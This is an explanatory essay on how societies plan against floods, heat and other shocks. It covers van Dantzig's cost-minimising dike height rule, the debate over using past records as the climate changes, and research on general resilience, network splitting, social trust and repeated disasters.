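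Dutch engineers had mostly built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record plus about three feet, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018). On 1 February 1953 the North Sea rose far above any recorded flood, broke the dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up a commission, which asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the new dikes should be. Van Dantzig gave their answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). No practical height would be completely safe, so the best height was the one that minimized the combined cost of construction and future floods.

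Suppose the sea now has a chance p of overtopping a dike in any year, and a flood would destroy property worth V. Tide records at Hook of Holland showed that the chance of the sea reaching a given level falls by a constant proportion with each extra centimetre. If engineers raise the dike by X metres, the yearly chance of overtopping therefore becomes pe^(−aX), where a is the rate at which the chance falls with height. At Hook of Holland, about 25 cm of extra height halved the chance, so a was about 2.8 per metre.

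The expected loss each year is then pVe^(−aX). To cover such losses for ever, the government could set aside a fund and pay for floods out of the interest. At a discount rate d, the fund has to be pVe^(−aX)/d. If each metre of heightening costs k, the total cost is

C(X) = kX + pVe^(−aX)/d

The first term rises with height and the second falls. The total is lowest where one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which is where the derivative is zero:

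k = apVe^(−aX)/d

Solving for X gives the rule:

X = ln(apV/(dk))/a

Suppose a dike has a 1% yearly chance of flooding (p) and protects property worth €10 billion (V). Let a be 3 per metre, the discount rate (d) 4% and the cost of heightening (k) €200 million per metre. Then apV is €300 million and dk is €8 million, a ratio of 37.5. The natural logarithm of 37.5 is 3.62, so the best extra height is 3.62/3, or 1.21 metres. This reduces the yearly chance of a flood by a factor of 37.5, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3,750.

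Without the dike work, planners would need a €2.5 billion fund for future floods. The first metre of height costs €200 million and reduces the fund to about €124 million. A second metre would cost another €200 million but reduce the fund by only €118 million, so the best height is between one and two metres. The total is lowest at 1.21 metres, where the dike costs €242 million and the fund is €67 million, for a total of about €308 million.

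The remaining chance of a flood is dk/(aV), which does not depend on p. Two districts with equally valuable property should therefore end up equally safe, even if one starts with a much lower dike. By this rule, a district whose property is worth half as much should accept twice the chance of a flood. Van Dantzig knew that property value did not adequately measure what a flood destroys. He suggested multiplying V by a factor to cover deaths and social disruption, and tried a factor of two, but wrote that the authorities would have to choose the factor because scientists could not.

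### How much depends on the constants

Van Dantzig acknowledged in a section on "the doubtful constants" that his inputs were uncertain. If he took the worst realistic value of every constant at once, the dikes at Hook of Holland had to be 6.73 metres high, compared with 4.25 metres at the time. He thought this combination too pessimistic and considered about 6 metres safe enough. He also allowed for the dikes to sink relative to the sea by roughly 0.7 metres per century, so planners were designing for a foreseeable rise in the water long before they worried about greenhouse gases.

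One of van Dantzig's conclusions needed correcting. His solution brings the chance of a flood back to the same value each time the dike is raised. Carel Eijgenraam points out in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that in a growing economy, the expected yearly loss should stay within a fixed range instead. The chance of a flood therefore has to fall as the property behind the dike becomes more valuable. In the example, if the property doubles in value, the best dike is 23 cm higher.

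Errors in a model's constants often matter less than errors in its form. Oddo, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections*, reran van Dantzig's calculation with his original numbers and got a best dike heightening of 2.35 metres. When they drew the constants at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times, the answer rose by only 5 cm. A better model of sea level, which allowed for sudden ice loss, raised it to 2.6 metres. Then they replaced van Dantzig's straight-line extrapolation of storm surges with the generalised extreme value distribution, and the answer rose to 4.5 metres. Most of the uncertainty came from the distribution's shape parameter, which is also hard to estimate for extreme heat. They also found that a dike meant to withstand the 10,000-year flood might in some plausible futures fail to withstand the 100-year flood.

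### Do past records still describe the future?

Suppose engineers raise the dike in the example by 1.21 metres, but the sea ends up half a metre higher than they assumed. The dike is effectively 0.5 metres lower, which multiplies the chance of a flood by e^(3 × 0.5), or about 4.5. The yearly chance is then about 1 in 840 instead of the planned 1 in 3,750, even though the engineers followed the rule exactly.

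Half a metre of sea-level rise would increase flood frequency less at the Dutch dike than at a typical coastal site. *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise* (Hunter, 2012) analysed 198 tide records from around the world and found that this rise would typically multiply the frequency of floods by between 16 and 1,600. The multiplier is largest where the highest water level varies little from year to year, because half a metre there is far outside the normal range. New York resembles the Dutch example, since the same rise would turn its 100-year sea level into roughly a 20-year one, according to *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019).

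In 2008 the hydrologist Christopher Milly and six colleagues declared that "stationarity is dead". Stationarity is the assumption that floods, droughts and river flows vary within fixed limits, so engineers can work out their odds from a long enough record. Milly's group argued that warming is altering both the averages and the extremes through heavier rain, smaller snowpacks and shifting winds. Dams and drains last for decades, and in that time these changes could take rivers outside the range of the record. The group wanted engineers to use probabilities that change over time.

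Two other hydrologists, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), objected in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity is Immortal!* They accept that the environment is changing, but argue that a model in which the odds change has more parameters to estimate from the same data, so its estimates are less precise. The loss of precision is worth accepting if the engineer has a reliable account of how the odds will change, because the estimates will then be less biased. But if the account comes from an unreliable climate projection, the estimates may become both less precise and more biased, and the engineer would have done better to use the old record with a generous allowance for error.

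In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) replied that they had never proposed designing from climate models alone, and that they regard projections as samples of possible futures. They pointed out that a trend can be real and growing for decades before it stands out from natural variation. An engineer who waits for statistical proof may therefore build a generation of dams to the wrong standard. They admitted that nobody had yet found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

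The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and which is right depends on the hazard. For sea level and heat, the direction of change is certain and its size is roughly known, so an engineer who relies only on past records will almost certainly build structures that are too low or get too hot. The objection is much stronger for rivers in regions where climate models disagree about rainfall.

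American engineers still design drainage mostly from rainfall records. They take their design rainfall from Atlas 14, a set of tables from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2024) noted that the tables assume that the climate is not changing and that in some states they were twenty years old. NOAA planned a replacement, Atlas 15, with one volume for present rainfall and another for projected rainfall. The Daily Herald reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review of the second volume in 2025 and that work on it stopped for months. Slides by NOAA's Bridget Smith (2025) describe a full release with only one volume, which will account for trends up to the present but not project them forward.

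### Designing with a safety margin

An engineer who accepts that the sea will rise, but doesn't know how far, can add a margin. Building too low usually costs more than building too high. In the dike example, if the sea rises by half a metre and the engineers haven't allowed for it, the total cost is €132 million more than with the right dike. If they allow for that rise and it doesn't happen, they waste €48 million. So when the two outcomes are equally likely, the cheapest plan is to add 34 cm, which is more than the average rise of 25 cm.

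Hunter turned this reasoning into a formula. If the projected rise has an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and follows a bell curve, the dike must go up by

m + as²/2

to keep the expected number of floods the same. With an a of 3, an average rise of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2, the dike needs 0.56 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.4, it needs 0.74 metres, because doubling the uncertainty makes the margin four times as large. Hunter applied the method to the 198 tide records with a projection that averaged 1 metre over this century and could not exceed 2. The average allowance was 1.44 metres.

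The margin also depends on how long the structure has to last and how the owner feels about risk. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (Buchanan, Kopp and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a homeowner in Boston with a mortgage from 2020 to 2050. On a high emissions path, raising the house by 0.3 metres would keep the chance of a flood at an average of 1% a year, with a lower chance in the early years and a higher one later. A more cautious owner could raise the house enough to keep the chance at or below 1% every year. Across American tide gauges, the height needed for this exceeds the expected sea-level rise by an average of 4 cm in 2050 and 60 cm in 2100.

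Calculating any of these margins requires a probability distribution for sea level, but under deep uncertainty there is no agreed distribution. Buchanan and colleagues let planners who only partly trust the experts' probabilities give those probabilities partial weight and assign the rest to a worst case. This is a sensible way to be cautious, but planners still have to choose the weight.

### What planned adaptation has achieved

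The calculations above estimate benefits in advance. The evidence on whether planned measures work in practice is best for heat, because heatwaves are frequent and governments count deaths every day.

About 15,000 people died in the French heatwave of August 2003, and the government responded with a national plan of warnings, home visits and hospital preparations. In *Has the impact of heat waves on mortality changed in France since the European heat wave of summer 2003?* (2008), Anne Fouillet and colleagues used the relationship between temperature and deaths from 1975 to 2003 to predict the toll of another heatwave, in July 2006. The model predicted about 6,450 extra deaths, but there were about 2,070. Not all of the difference of nearly 4,400 is due to the plan, because people who remembered 2003 would have taken more care anyway.

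Tarik Benmarhnia and colleagues (2016) used a stronger design to study Montreal, which adopted a heat plan in 2004. They compared the change in deaths on hot days with the change on other summer days, because any general improvement in health care should reduce deaths on both. They attributed a reduction of about 2.5 deaths per hot day to the plan.

Warnings seem to be less effective when little practical help accompanies them. *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality in 20 US cities* (Weinberger et al., 2018) compared days with an official alert with equally hot days without one. Deaths were 0.5% lower on alert days, with a margin of error from 2.8% lower to 1.9% higher. Only Philadelphia had a statistically significant reduction, of 4.4%. The city was known for following up its alerts with a telephone helpline and home visits, which may explain the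 result, but one such result among 20 cities could easily arise by chance.

The benefits of heat plans look larger over a longer period. Elisa Gallo and colleagues (2024) estimated that heat killed about 47,700 people in Europe in 2023, and that the toll would have been 80% higher if Europeans had been as vulnerable to heat as they were at the start of the century. The 80% figure reflects every change over that period, including those in air conditioning and medical care, so it is probably an upper limit on what heat plans achieved.

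Better forecasts also save lives and money. In *Fatal Errors* (2023), Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine matched twelve years of American deaths with the forecasts people had received. More people died when the forecast had been too mild, but forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce deaths. *Fatal Errors* estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. For hurricanes, Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik (2024) estimated that improvements in forecasting since 2007 had cut total costs by 19%, or about $5 billion per storm. Both studies rely on forecast errors that people could not have known about beforehand, so their results are more convincing than a comparison of places with good and bad warning systems.

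Flood defences are harder to evaluate, because a flood that a wall keeps out leaves no damage to count. The closest thing to a test is comparing two similar floods. The North Sea surge of 1953 killed 307 people in England and flooded about 24,000 homes. In December 2013 the water rose as high or higher along much of the same coast, but flooded only about 2,800 properties. By then England had built better defences, including the Thames Barrier, and set up a warning service, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the defences from those of the warnings. It also doesn't account for any building that the defences encouraged behind them.

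Most figures for the return on defences are therefore projections. Francesco Dottori and colleagues (2023) modelled river floods in Europe under 3°C of global warming and found that setting land aside to hold floodwater would cut yearly losses in 2100 from €44 billion to about €8 billion, a return of roughly four euros per euro spent. The World Resources Institute (2025), a research organisation in Washington, examined 320 adaptation projects in 12 countries and estimated their benefits at more than $10 per dollar invested over ten years. But this figure comes from appraisals written largely to justify the investments. It is also an average, which is a poor guide to how much more to spend. The dike in the example returns about ten euros per euro spent overall, but only one euro per euro spent on the last centimetre of its height.

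### Does good adaptation need accurate predictions?

In 2009 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, proposed a $100 billion fund to help vulnerable countries with climate change. Two British researchers argued that the best guide to spending it would be "highly accurate localised predictions" from climate models. In *Climate Models are the Answer* (2009), Pielke contrasted their view with the conclusion of *Climate prediction* (2009), a book chapter he had just written with Dessai, Hulme and a third colleague.

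The chapter argues, against a common belief, that societies can adapt well before scientists can tell them accurately what to expect. People already prepare for earthquakes without knowing when they will come. The chapter also argues that much of the uncertainty about regional climate will remain whatever scientists do, and that climate is usually only one of several things a planner doesn't know. The future demand for water, for example, may be as hard to predict as the rain. A very precise prediction can even do harm if a planner trusts it too much. Dessai and colleagues therefore recommend testing each plan against a wide range of plausible futures and choosing one that does well enough in all of them, which is called robust decision-making. Climate modellers were then asking for computers a thousand times more powerful, but Dessai and colleagues thought society would gain more from studying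 which decisions are vulnerable to uncertainty.

The dike example partly supports them. If engineers know only that the sea will rise by either nothing or half a metre, and add the 34 cm margin, the total cost is at most 8% higher than with perfect foresight, so a better prediction would be worth very little. But if the sea might rise by either nothing or 2 metres, engineers following the same reasoning would add 1.77 metres, and if the rise never came, the town would have spent nearly twice as much as it needed to. The value of prediction therefore depends on how wide the range is and how expensive it is to cover all of it. Predicting sea level matters little for a structure that will last until 2050 but a great deal for one that has to last until 2100, unless engineers can build it in stages.

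Their claim also concerns climate projections decades ahead, not weather forecasts, where the studies of heat and hurricanes show that accuracy is valuable. Dessai later joined a larger group of climate and social scientists, including Moss and Meehl, in writing the less combative *Hell and High Water*. The paper lists better foresight as one of four things that adaptation needs from science, along with analysing decisions, identifying vulnerabilities and developing options.

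## What helps a society cope with a shock nobody forecast?

A planner who expects the sea to rise by between zero and two metres can still compare sea walls, but nobody can compare defences against a hazard they haven't foreseen. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky therefore argued that societies should spend less on predicting the next disaster and more on the ability to handle whichever one comes. Ecologists and economists later tried to work out what this ability consists of. There is some evidence that it matters, but it is much harder to test than a sea wall.

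### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In 1979 a reactor overheated at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident seemed to refute an article Wildavsky had recently published, which argued that refusing all risk is the riskiest policy. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that people make technology safe by finding out what goes wrong with it, so a rule against all errors would stop them from learning. He used "anticipation" for preventing harm before it occurs and "resilience" for overcoming difficulties afterwards. The harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, so a society that tries to guard against every possible harm uses up resources it will need when something else goes wrong.

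For energy policy, this meant keeping several sources instead of trying to identify the safest one. If solar power proved vulnerable to a change in the climate, for example, nuclear power could fill the gap. Wildavsky added that he would want to limit nuclear power too if it were about to dominate the industry.

Nine years later, Wildavsky turned the argument into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The sociologist James Short, reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), described its three premises. The "principle of uncertainty" is that nobody can be sure what an action will lead to. The "axiom of connectedness" is that the same things bring both safety and harm, as when a drug cures one illness and causes another. The "rule of sacrifice" is that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For instance, if a government rescues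 every large firm that gets into trouble, the whole economy becomes worse at adjusting to change. Short notes that Wildavsky wanted people to meet the unknown in small doses to maintain their ability to cope.

A society's ability to cope with an unforeseen shock depends on resources that are useful in almost any crisis. In an article for Econlib, an economics website, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky list organisation, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication.

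Wildavsky accepted anticipation when people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. According to Short, the book favours anticipation only when people can predict the change and know what to do about it. If either is missing, Wildavsky preferred to rely more on resilience, because a mistaken precaution may do harm and uses up money that could have made people safer in other ways. The Dutch dikes meet both conditions, since tide records gave the odds of a flood and engineers knew how to keep one out. The 1979 letter also recommends guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society has to anticipate difficulties it could not recover from, which limits trial and error to mistakes that people can survive.

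The case for resilience is stronger when more of the serious harms are surprises. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, attributes to Wildavsky the view that "many, perhaps most" of them are. Suppose a city can spend the same money either on defences that would reduce the damage from any of five named threats by 80%, or on general capacity that would reduce the damage from any shock by 20%. If all shocks are equally damaging, general capacity is the better purchase only when fewer than one in four shocks is on the list. That share must vary widely between places. In a Dutch coastal town, where flooding is by far the largest danger, the named defences would probably be the better purchase.

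The weakest part of the argument is the claim that economic growth is the best protection. The Econlib article says that "a little richer is a lot safer," and people in rich countries live much longer than people in poor ones. But Short objects that some of this improvement came from anticipation, because governments monitored public health to prevent disease. In a 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman accepts the claim on average but doubts that it holds for further gains in wealth in countries that are already rich. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada, but its residents had a much higher life expectancy.

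Wealth also gave less protection than expected against COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) reports that high-income and upper-middle-income countries had 48% of the world's population but 53% of estimated COVID-19 deaths up to September 2021, even though they had vaccinated a far larger share of their people. This was probably due in large part to their older populations, but governments still could not assume that wealth would be enough.

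### Nine conditions for general resilience

Wildavsky mostly described things a society should have more of. Carpenter and colleagues, a group of ecologists and economists, focused more on how a society is organized. They listed nine conditions that support general resilience: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness, monitoring, leadership and trust.

Diversity helps when several things do the same job but react differently to a shock, so that some of them keep working. In the 1840s, poor people in Ireland lived largely on potatoes, mostly of one variety. Nearly all the plants were vulnerable to the blight that arrived in 1845. About a million people died in the famine that followed, which British policy made worse. A second variety that resisted the blight would have helped more than extra fields of the first. Carpenter and colleagues apply the same reasoning to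 people, because a team with varied experience is often better at solving a complicated problem.

Modularity means dividing a system into compartments so that damage in one does not reach the others. Firebreaks in forests and quarantine in epidemics both work this way. Short recounts an example from Lee Clarke's study of a state office building in Binghamton, New York. In 1981 an electrical fault there started a fire that released toxic coolant from a transformer, and contaminated soot spread through the building and into the streets. The state fire code required builders to seal ventilation shafts near a mechanical room, which would have kept the soot inside that room, but the state had exempted its own buildings.

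Connections to other places can help a society recover from a shock, as they help an ecosystem. After a fire or hurricane destroys a forest, seeds from neighbouring forests can restart it. When floods ruined much of Bangladesh's rice crop in 1998, private traders imported large amounts of rice from India, which helped keep prices down and prevent a famine. These connections can also spread harm, as when bank failures spread from one country to another or when Russia's 2010 grain export ban raised the price of bread abroad.

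Reserves are whatever survives a shock and can restart what was lost. When Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, it buried the surrounding land in ash, but some pocket gophers survived in their burrows. Their digging brought old soil to the surface, where plants could grow. A town's reserves may include retired nurses, or residents who remember how their parents managed without electricity.

Monitoring can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. British scientists could recognise the ozone loss they reported in 1985 only because they had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected that spray cans could damage it.

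Feedbacks are effects that influence their own cause. Some of them speed up a collapse once a system crosses a threshold, so managers try to keep the system well away from it. When farmers let phosphorus build up in the soil, they bring nearby lakes closer to the threshold at which toxic algae take over and kill fish. Reducing the phosphorus makes a lake better able to absorb an unexpected shock from any source. Carpenter and colleagues also want people to feel the consequences of what they do to a shared resource soon enough to change course, although they admit this is hard to arrange.

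Nestedness means that small units of government sit inside larger ones and each can act at its own scale, so if one level fails, another may still work. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal emergency agency responded slowly, but local US Coast Guard commanders had the authority to start rescues without waiting for Washington. The Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people.

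Leadership matters because a few people often decide how a community reorganises. In Iwanuma, a Japanese city hit by the 2011 tsunami, officials moved most displaced survivors into temporary housing near a large hospital, together with their old neighbours. Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, suggest that this is why survivors who had lived nearest the coast were no more likely than others to die in the following three years.

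Trust lets people cooperate before they know how things will turn out. After a storm, a household may share its water if earlier dealings with its neighbours have led it to expect them to return the favour. Without that experience, it has a reason to hoard.

Carpenter and colleagues compiled this list from earlier research and did not test the conditions one by one. They say more research is needed to find out whether some matter more than others. Some of the conditions also conflict, most obviously modularity and openness, because separating a system's parts to keep trouble out can also keep out help.

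### What is the cost of splitting a network?

If 100 towns, each with its own power station, share a single electricity grid, a fault that spreads to every station it can reach blacks out all 100. If engineers split the grid into ten separate sections of ten towns, the same fault blacks out only ten towns.

But the split also prevents towns in different sections from sharing power. Suppose every station can produce 5% more power than its own town uses. If one station breaks down on the single grid, the other 99 have enough spare power for 4.95 towns, and nobody goes short. On the split grid, the nine other stations in the section have enough for only 0.45 of a town, so the town with the broken station loses 55% of its supply. To cover the whole loss, each station would need about 11% spare capacity (1/9), eleven times the roughly 1% (1/99) needed on the single grid.

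A local disaster makes the difference larger. If a storm disables four stations in the same section, the remaining 96 stations on the single grid can supply all four towns. On the split grid, the other six stations in the section can spare less than a third of the power one town needs.

If every outage lasts a day, a spreading fault causes 90 more town-days of outage on the single grid than on the split one, while a single breakdown causes 0.55 more on the split grid. So, ignoring storms, splitting the grid is worthwhile if there are fewer than about 164 single breakdowns for every spreading fault. An engineer can estimate that ratio from a long record of faults, but no such record exists for a type of failure that has never happened.

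Real networks can have any number of links between these two extremes. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) uses simulations and approximate mathematics to study the effect of adding links between two power grids. The first few links make a grid's largest failures less frequent, because its neighbour absorbs some of the excess load. Too many links make them more frequent again, partly because the neighbour's failures spread more easily. The two effects balance at some number of links in between. However, the links also add load to the combined system, which suffers larger failures as a whole.

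The size of the shock also matters. In the model from *Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (2015), linking two networks delays failures when the overload is small but spreads them when the disturbance is large. Both results come from simplified models, but they suggest that operators could overestimate how safe a link is, because small faults are common and for years operators may see only the link's benefits. One compromise is a link that people can cut quickly, such as a power line with a circuit breaker or a border that officials can close in an epidemic. This works only if someone notices the trouble before it crosses the link.

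### Do repeated shocks make people more resilient?

If people learn from error, as Wildavsky claimed, populations that have suffered many setbacks should cope better with the next one. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, tested something close to this by reanalysing archaeological radiocarbon dates from the past 30,000 years in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics. More people generally leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from a period is a rough index of population. The team fitted a growth curve to each region's index and defined a downturn as a period when the index was significantly below the curve. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

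The team gave each downturn two scores. Resistance measures how little the index fell, and resilience measures how far it had recovered by the end. If b is the index at the start, x its lowest value and e its value at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If the index falls from 100 to 60 and then climbs back to 90, its resistance is 0.43 and its resilience is 0.6. Resilience is 0 when there is no recovery and 1 when recovery is full. The median resilience in the study was 0.64.

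Of the factors the team examined, the frequency of downturns was most strongly related to both scores, explaining 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farming and herding populations had more downturns than most others. Riris and colleagues suggest that food production made people more vulnerable, but repeated exposure then made them better at coping.

The way the team measured frequency weakens this result. They divided the number of downturns a region had experienced so far by the length of the current one. A region's fifth downturn scores 100 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 500. Short downturns probably also tend to be shallow, so some of the correlation may come from the formula. The team also excluded studies that reported no downturns, which may have removed the populations that resisted shocks best. There was no clear evidence of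 a cause for 65 of the 154 downturns. An increase in dated finds doesn't show that the original population recovered, since newcomers may have moved in.

Forests show a similar pattern. Cole, Bhagwat and Willis, in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* (2014), found that tropical forests recovered faster where disturbances had been more frequent over thousands of years. They warn against applying this to modern human damage, which is often very different from natural disturbance. Other researchers have found that increasing disturbance slows recovery, and treat the slowdown as a sign that a system is losing resilience.

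Both studies are consistent with Wildavsky's view that exposure to shocks builds the capacity to handle them, but neither shows how. Riris and colleagues speculate that crises led people to learn more about their land and to strengthen the networks through which they shared knowledge. Their study's timescale also limits what a modern government can learn from the result, because a population can recover well over the course of a century even though several generations lived through the decline.

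### Do social ties and trust help?

Aida and colleagues happened to have surveyed older people in Iwanuma seven months before the tsunami, including 860 in the coastal district that it flooded. Researchers usually interview survivors only after a disaster, so they miss the people who died and rely on memories that may have changed. Of these 860 people, 33 died on the day of the tsunami and another 95 died over the next 38 months.

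In the period after the disaster, people who had reported meeting friends died at less than half the rate of those who had not, even after the team adjusted for age, illness and disability (ratio 0.46, margin of error 0.26 to 0.82). On the day of the disaster, friendships gave no measurable protection. People who met friends or lived with their families seemed more likely to die, perhaps because they stopped to help others or waited to leave together, but there were too few deaths to be sure. Location mattered most that day. The odds of dying were about 23 times as high for people living within 500 metres of the sea as for those more than 2 kilometres away, so a sea wall or a house on higher ground would have protected people more than friendships did.

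Sociable older people also tend to outlive isolated ones in ordinary times, so the later result doesn't prove that ties matter more after a disaster. *Neighborhood Ties Reduced Depressive Symptoms in Older Disaster Survivors* examines changes in ties among 3,111 people in the same city. The average depressive symptom score rose slightly, from 2.93 to 3.19, among those who lost their ties to neighbours, and hardly changed among those who had no ties before or after. Depression may also cause people to withdraw from their neighbours.

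For a government, the more important question is whether it can create such ties. Lee, Aldrich and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital building interventions and self-reported post-disaster recovery in Ofunato, Japan*, surveyed more than 1,000 residents of another city that the tsunami damaged, where older residents ran a new community centre. Active participants in the centre reported better recovery for their families and neighbourhoods than similar people who did not take part. But the participants chose to join and may have been more hopeful to begin with.

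COVID-19 was not a complete surprise, because epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, but few governments had planned for one like it. Bollyky and colleagues compared infection and death rates in 177 countries, after adjusting for conditions such as age, income and population density. Countries that scored higher on pandemic preparedness did not do meaningfully better, but those where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 12.9% of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3%. It is far from certain that trust was the cause, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways, and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United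 States* found a similar association within one country, between higher trust and fewer deaths.

### Is resilience more than another word for survival?

If people call a city resilient because it recovered, they can't use its resilience to explain the recovery. Part of the difficulty is that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as recovery. In *The Rise of Resilience*, Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) ask how fast and how far a city must rebound to count as resilient. After Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans looked like a failure to people who expected it to return to its former state, but less so to those who only expected it to function again. Boin and colleagues also note that Wildavsky's book won much praise but inspired little empirical work.

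Researchers can best answer the charge of circularity by measuring a capacity before a shock and then checking whether it predicts recovery. Aida's team did this for friendships, and Bollyky's team did it for preparedness scores, which failed the test, showing that claims of this kind can be disproved. But neither study tests whether a capacity is general. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same communities through several unrelated shocks and see whether those that did well in a flood also did well in an epidemic. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open question, and that only a few case studies show whether strategies for general resilience work in the long run. They also accept that the cost may prove too high to justify spending more.

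### Who bears the cost of learning from error?

Short criticises Wildavsky for adding up benefits and harms across society while saying little about who gets which. When a factory's mistake poisons its neighbours, society may learn from it, but the neighbours are the ones harmed. Short also doubts that companies and governments will learn as honestly as the theory requires, since both often cut corners or hide information to avoid short-term costs. New York, for instance, exempted its own buildings from the fire code.

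Wildavsky had answered part of this in 1979. He argued that precautions also have victims, because if a country pays more for energy to avoid the risks of nuclear power, the extra cost hurts poor people most. This is a fair point about expensive precautions, but it doesn't help the factory's neighbours, for whom compensation is a better answer. Katzman argues that people find new technologies least acceptable when a few victims bear the losses, and that spreading the loss is itself a form of resilience. He was therefore surprised that Wildavsky attacked the American system of injury lawsuits. Wildavsky complained that suing had become so easy that doctors ordered unnecessary tests and companies held back new products, so that a system meant to repair harm had become another expensive precaution.

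Relying on social ties can also leave people out. *From goods to goats*, a study of recovery from the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, points out that communities trust and accept only some people. If a government leaves recovery to neighbours, help may therefore reach only the well-connected. Carpenter and colleagues note that people tend to be worse off in several ways where incomes are very unequal, and infer that inequality reduces a society's ability to respond to disasters. On that view, public help for the poor is part of general resilience, although the evidence is indirect.

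### Can a bad system be resilient?

Nelson and colleagues' warning that resilience isn't always good applies to governments and criminals as well as to farming towns. The North Korean government outlasted a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of its people. A smuggling ring with diverse routes, separate cells, hidden reserves and strong trust among its members is harder for the police to break up.

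Damage can also sustain itself. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a disaster weakens a community's ability to organise and can set off new feedbacks that keep the community damaged. The longer this lasts, the harder recovery becomes. For example, if shops close because customers have left, more customers may leave because the shops have closed, and this cycle can continue despite a good deal of outside help.

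Supporters of general resilience reply that it includes the ability to transform as well as to recover, as Carpenter and colleagues' definition states. Supporters can also specify what they want to preserve, such as the lives and health of North Koreans rather than their government. But this means a town's residents have to decide what they want to keep before the town spends money on resilience, and a family that owns a house on the flood plain may disagree with a family that rents one.

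## Does preparing for expected events leave a society more exposed to unexpected ones?

Adaptation and general resilience compete for money, but some researchers go further and argue that adaptation can itself weaken a society against events its planners did not foresee. A sea wall gives little protection from a storm that exceeds its design level. If the wall has also encouraged thousands of people to settle behind it, such a storm may do more damage than it would have done without the wall. There is good evidence that defences stop working beyond their design level, but much less evidence that they leave a society worse off overall.

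### When a second disaster strikes the same place

The broadest comparison is *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022), which covers 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. Both events in a pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart, so the second tested what people had done since the first.

The team scored how much the damage had changed between the two events, from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase. A change of more than about 50% usually counted as large. They scored changes in hazard, exposure, vulnerability and management shortcomings (such as faulty levees or poor warnings) in the same way. One researcher proposed the scores for each pair and a second checked them. The core team then reviewed them, followed by the people who had written up the case and finally all the authors.

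Management had improved in 71% of the pairs and vulnerability had fallen in 80%. For floods, the change in damage had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the change in hazard, 0.60 with the change in vulnerability and 0.55 with the change in exposure, where 1 is a perfect match. For droughts, the change in damage correlated with changes in hazard and exposure, but not significantly with the change in vulnerability. One possible reason is that helping one group of water users often harms another, as when farmers' irrigation leaves less drinking water.

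The second event was more hazardous than the first in 18 pairs. In seven of these the hazard score was +2, and the team called these events unprecedented because local people had probably never experienced anything like them. Damage rose in six of the seven and fell in none. In the other 11 pairs, where the hazard increased only slightly, damage rose in five, stayed the same in four and fell in two. This suggests that preparations are often adequate for a slightly larger event but seldom for a much larger one. With so few pairs, though, a contrast this strong would arise by chance about one time in nine.

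Malmö, in Sweden, had one of the unprecedented floods in 2014. The rain that fell in six hours had an average return period of 135 years, compared with 24 years for a storm a few years earlier. In the densest parts of the city, rainwater and sewage share pipes. The 2014 storm overwhelmed them and flooded basements across the city, causing about €66 million of direct damage, compared with €6 million in the earlier storm.

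Cape Town had prepared for drought. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, the city gained a new dam, and officials developed plans to restrict water use and raise prices. The next drought began in 2015 and lasted four years. It nearly emptied the reserves and cost about €180 million, far more than the earlier one.

In two places, damage fell even though the hazard had increased. A storm in Barcelona caused €33.6 million of damage in 1995, and another caused €3.5 million in 2018. Between the two, the city spent about €136 million on sewers and other structures and installed a system that controls them in real time using rain gauges and water levels. But the second storm may not have been worse. It dropped 45 mm of rain in 21 hours, while the first dropped 38 mm in four, so its average intensity was much lower, and intense rain is usually what overwhelms drains.

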